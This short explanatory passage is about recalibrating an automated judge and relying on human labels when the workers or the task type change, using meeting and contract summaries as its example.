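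Old labels are less useful after the workers or the tasks change. New workers make different mistakes, so people need to label some of the new workers' answers before anyone relies on the old error rates. For a new kind of task, the judge's record is of little use. A judge tested on summaries of meetings might miss most of the errors in summaries of contracts, so the pipeline should send all the new work to people until they have labelled enough to measure the judge on it.
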